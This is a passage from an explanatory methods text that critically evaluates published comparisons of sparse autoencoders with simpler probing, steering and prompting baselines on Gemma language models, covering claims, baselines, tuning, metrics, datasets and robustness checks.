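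The source of the data also matters. ImageNot and ImageNet differ in many ways, but both contain images that people had put on the web. Fang and colleagues deliberately used images that experts had collected for a specific purpose. In gene-network research, a new catalogue partly changes the question, and in treatment-effect research, the simulation may favour methods that share its assumptions. These factors probably explain part of the difference between fields, though no study has measured them all together.

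In a new comparison, a researcher can use the available datasets to estimate one method's lead over another and how much that lead varies across datasets. If it varies a lot, the researcher should report which kinds of data suit which method, because an overall ranking will probably not hold for the next dataset.

### Neutral comparisons and registered plans

Nießl and colleagues recommend comparisons by neutral authors, who know all the methods equally well and have no new method to promote. Such authors are less likely to tune one method harder or to prefer the metric on which it wins. Readers can check neutrality only partly, for example by looking up which methods the authors have published on. Replacing the methods' names with letters until the analysis is complete also helps, because the analyst can't make choices to favour a particular method.

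Researchers can also register their plans in advance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this in two steps. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the data split, the metric and the baselines. They may check for missing values or coding errors before this step, but not for relations between the inputs and the outcome. Before opening the test data, they register the plan for the final test. Hofman and colleagues tried the procedure with machine-learning researchers and concluded that several might have reported biased results without it.

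A registered plan limits researchers' freedom to make choices after seeing the results, but the choices in the plan can still be poor. Hofman and colleagues describe a model of how often people share social-media posts. Its accuracy is close to 100% when it predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares, because hardly any posts do. When the task is to predict the number of shares, the same data and model specification explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could register the easier task, follow the plan exactly and still give readers a false impression. Similarly, even neutral authors will reproduce a repository's bias if they take all their data from it.

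The plan for the hospital comparison should also list the robustness checks and state how each failure will change the claim. For example:

> If another method has a higher AUC than method A, we will claim only that method A has a lower error rate. If that advantage disappears when we exclude the two largest hospitals, we will say so in the abstract. We will report every check in this plan, whatever its result.

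## Judging a published comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders are one of the most popular methods in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks represent information. In 2025, two studies reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting and controlling concepts in language models. A 2026 reply disputed part of that result. This section describes the three studies and then evaluates them step by step, from the claim to the robustness checks.

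### Sparse autoencoders, probing and steering

As a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely stands for one concept, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates the list $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

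$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Researchers call each direction $d_j$ a feature, and $z_j$ measures how active it is. Training rewards an accurate sum in which almost every $z_j$ is zero. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, they usually have a language model label each feature based on texts that activate it.

Probing means detecting a concept from a model's activations, for example with a classifier that predicts whether a text is about baseball. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, for example so that its answers mention baseball. The difference in means is a simple method for both. It averages the activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it, which gives a direction $w$. For an activation vector $x$, the product $x \cdot w$ is used to detect the concept, and adding $\alpha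 w$ to $x$ steers the model with strength $\alpha$.

### Results on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on one or both of these tasks, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in another sense, to catch methods that react to the word alone.

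Detection scores are AUCs. For steering, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ten unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0. If a method's strength was adjustable, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on the other five.

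| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, light fine-tuning of activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, light fine-tuning of weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
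| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probe uses the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes and fits a logistic regression to them. The five baselines, which use the raw activations, are logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. The team tried ten settings for each baseline.

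The researchers tested whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when training data were scarce (as few as two examples) or classes were very unequal. When some training labels were wrong or the test data differed in kind, validation scores were a poor guide, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

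### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had not done sparse autoencoders full justice. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, their pipeline works as follows:

1. For each feature and post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold.
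2. Score every pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. Ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Drop features with a low output score, an estimate of how much a feature affects what the model writes.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B at two layers, choosing the best of 20 strengths for each feature by cross-validation. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 with that model. Prompting still did better.

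### The claim

The subtitle of the AxBench paper is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Its steering experiment supports a narrower version:

Steering two Gemma models with a single Gemma Scope feature, chosen by its automatically generated label, scores lower on average than prompting, fine-tuning or steering with the difference in means. The concepts tested come from the same list of labels.

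Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "*can* outperform simple baselines". This is compatible with the narrower claim, since some features can steer well even if the average feature doesn't. But the title is stronger than their main result, which is that SAEs perform about as well as one fine-tuning method. Kantamneni and colleagues make a different claim, that adding SAE probes to a set of good baselines gives no improvement on average.

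### The baselines

AxBench compares sparse autoencoders with strong baselines from several families, including prompting, which is what most people would use. It doesn't test steering with a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the autoencoder's score of 0.165 one would have matched.

Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. This objection matters when judging how well a method reveals the model's internal workings. For someone who only wants to control the output, prompting is the obvious alternative, regardless of how the model learned to follow instructions.

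The reply's comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts but copied the LoRA scores from AxBench. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the new labels are simpler, and LoRA might also have scored higher on them. For a fair comparison, they would need to train LoRA and compute the difference in means on the same posts and tags.

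The probing study shows how easily a weak baseline can make autoencoders appear to win. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use a whole text instead of its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the whole text only to the SAE probes, the win rate of those probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to use. Two of the study's researchers helped build Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want the autoencoders to fail.

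Prompting's lead at steering survives this step, since both sides found it. The reply's tie with LoRA is unproven.

### The tuning

AxBench gave its supervised methods 144 labelled texts per concept and the ordinary autoencoder none. Wu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by using those texts to choose the autoencoder's feature. Steering did not improve, but detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference in means. The autoencoder's poor detection score was therefore mostly due to the wrong feature being chosen.

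Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench also put autoencoders at a disadvantage by using one steering strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering method probably doesn't explain the better results in their reply either. They set a feature's activity to a fixed value instead of adding its direction, and when Wu and colleagues tried that, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

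The remaining factors are the choice of features and concepts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) selected features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.289. However, they tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which can inflate the result. *From Input to Output* (2026) kept AxBench's concepts and steering procedure on Gemma-2-2B and only filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer. This raised the unfiltered score of 0.140 by 23.2%. Better selection therefore helps, but it didn't bring autoencoders near LoRA's score in either case.

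The reply's larger improvement probably depends on its new concepts as well. In AxBench, the concept is fixed first, and the method has to steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen search for well-matched pairs of features and tags, and test only those. Their pipeline also needs labelled posts, whereas sparse autoencoders originally appealed to researchers because they needed no labels. For steering, the reply therefore changes the method and the task more than it corrects poor tuning. The new method may still be good, but a comparison should list it under its own name and give its rivals the same labels.

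### The metric

The ranking of methods for concept detection on AxBench hardly changed when Wu and colleagues switched from AUC to F1, or when they added negative examples until only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

The steering score relies on a language model as judge. Jørgensen and Hansen print four answers that they think the judge misread, such as one with comments in Spanish that got 0 for the concept "spain". In three of the four, a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction would have made the total 0 anyway. They also had a small group of students rate answers, and the students were more generous on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method. Prompting's lead over the ordinary autoencoder, 0.894 to 0.165, is too large for occasional misreadings to explain.

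Many papers report an interpretability score instead of testing steering. To calculate it, one language model describes a feature from example texts, and another uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models to check whether this score predicts steering performance. Kendall's $\tau$ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so in about 35% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score had the lower steering score. The relation was stronger among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and absent among the least sparse.

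They also report that the relation vanishes once good steering features have been selected. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after it. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features. This problem doesn't affect the weak overall relation, which is reason enough not to use an interpretability score as evidence of steering ability.

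### The datasets

Taking the concepts from Gemma Scope's labels helps the autoencoders because every concept on the list supposedly has its own feature, but it hurts them when a label is wrong or describes only a surface pattern. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' low scores.

The synthetic texts are a bigger problem for the detection results. Counting words gives an AUC of 0.914 without looking inside the model. The best methods score only 0.03 higher, so this test shows little about which method detects abstract concepts best. The 113 probing datasets are stronger evidence because they cover many more kinds of text, including real headlines and social-media posts.

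The reply's datasets are the most selective, because a tag is included only if some feature matches it well. The average therefore overstates how well the pipeline would do on concepts that a user supplies. The pipeline also failed to transfer to a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well. They held out one layer and four forums while developing the pipeline and got similar results on them, so overfitting to the development data is not the main worry.

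### The aggregation

Averages over 500 concepts per layer are precise, but they all come from two models of one family and one collection of autoencoders. Testing more concepts would not show whether the result holds for other models.

The size of a lead also depends on how the scores are summarized. The difference in means has a 45% higher average steering score than the autoencoder but beats it on only 58.7% of concepts, with ties counted as half. The AxBench text gives this figure as 61.6%, while its table has 58.7%, but the order is the same either way. Prompting beats the autoencoder on 94.5% of concepts, so its result is far more robust than the one for the difference in means.

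Wang and colleagues report that their selection rule beats the output score by 52.52% on average, but the gains calculated from their average scores for the three language models are 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging the percentage gains for individual autoencoders could give a higher figure, because even a small improvement on a very low score is a large percentage gain. The rule did better on all three models, but the 52.52% figure is a poor measure of the size of the improvement.

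### The checks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with partly random references. If a benchmark rewards finding a model's real concepts, the trained autoencoders should score much higher. The table shows results for one architecture on Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

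| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Features fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Features kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random rule for when features are active | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their references match trained autoencoders, but no single reference does so throughout. Their headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from two different references. The reference in the third row is also less random than it sounds. Each feature must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, but it can still have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a learned direction at right angles to that start. In tests with three training runs each, full training was significantly better in all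 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Korznikov and colleagues are right about the narrower conclusion that a good score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated six evaluations from the standard suite, SAEBench, on a fixed autoencoder, tracked scores during training, and used synthetic data with known features. For probing with one feature, the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap in the table, between 0.721 and 0.692, is smaller than that.

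Two evaluations, SCR and TPP, failed badly. SCR measures whether removing features corrects a biased classifier. On it, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP measures whether removing features damages one classifier without harming related ones. At its usual setting, its scores did not correlate with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. At other settings, scores on both evaluations got worse as training went on.

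The evaluation built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable, which supports their way of measuring probing performance, although even this evaluation was poor at distinguishing variants of the same architecture. Chanin did not examine AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen came closest to replicating it: they tested 100 random features with their original labels and got steering scores largely consistent with the published ones.

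### Usefulness for discovering unknown concepts

Every method that beat the autoencoders needs someone to supply the concept, either as a name or as labelled texts. An autoencoder learns features without being given a concept, and neither AxBench nor the main probing experiment tests whether those features help people find concepts they had not thought of.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe two small discoveries they made with sparse autoencoder features. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature was active on many sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. In another dataset, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to notice that ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They later got both insights from logistic regression, but by then they knew what to look for, so these cases don't show that logistic regression would have led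 them there first. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

Evidence also suggests that the dictionaries are incomplete. Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four architectures recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose. Chanin cites research in which two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. The lack of a dictionary feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

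A sparse autoencoder with an incomplete dictionary can still help a researcher notice something new. To test this fairly, an organizer could hide known flaws in several datasets and models, give one team sparse autoencoders and another team simpler tools such as probes and text clustering, and count how many flaws each team finds in the same amount of time.
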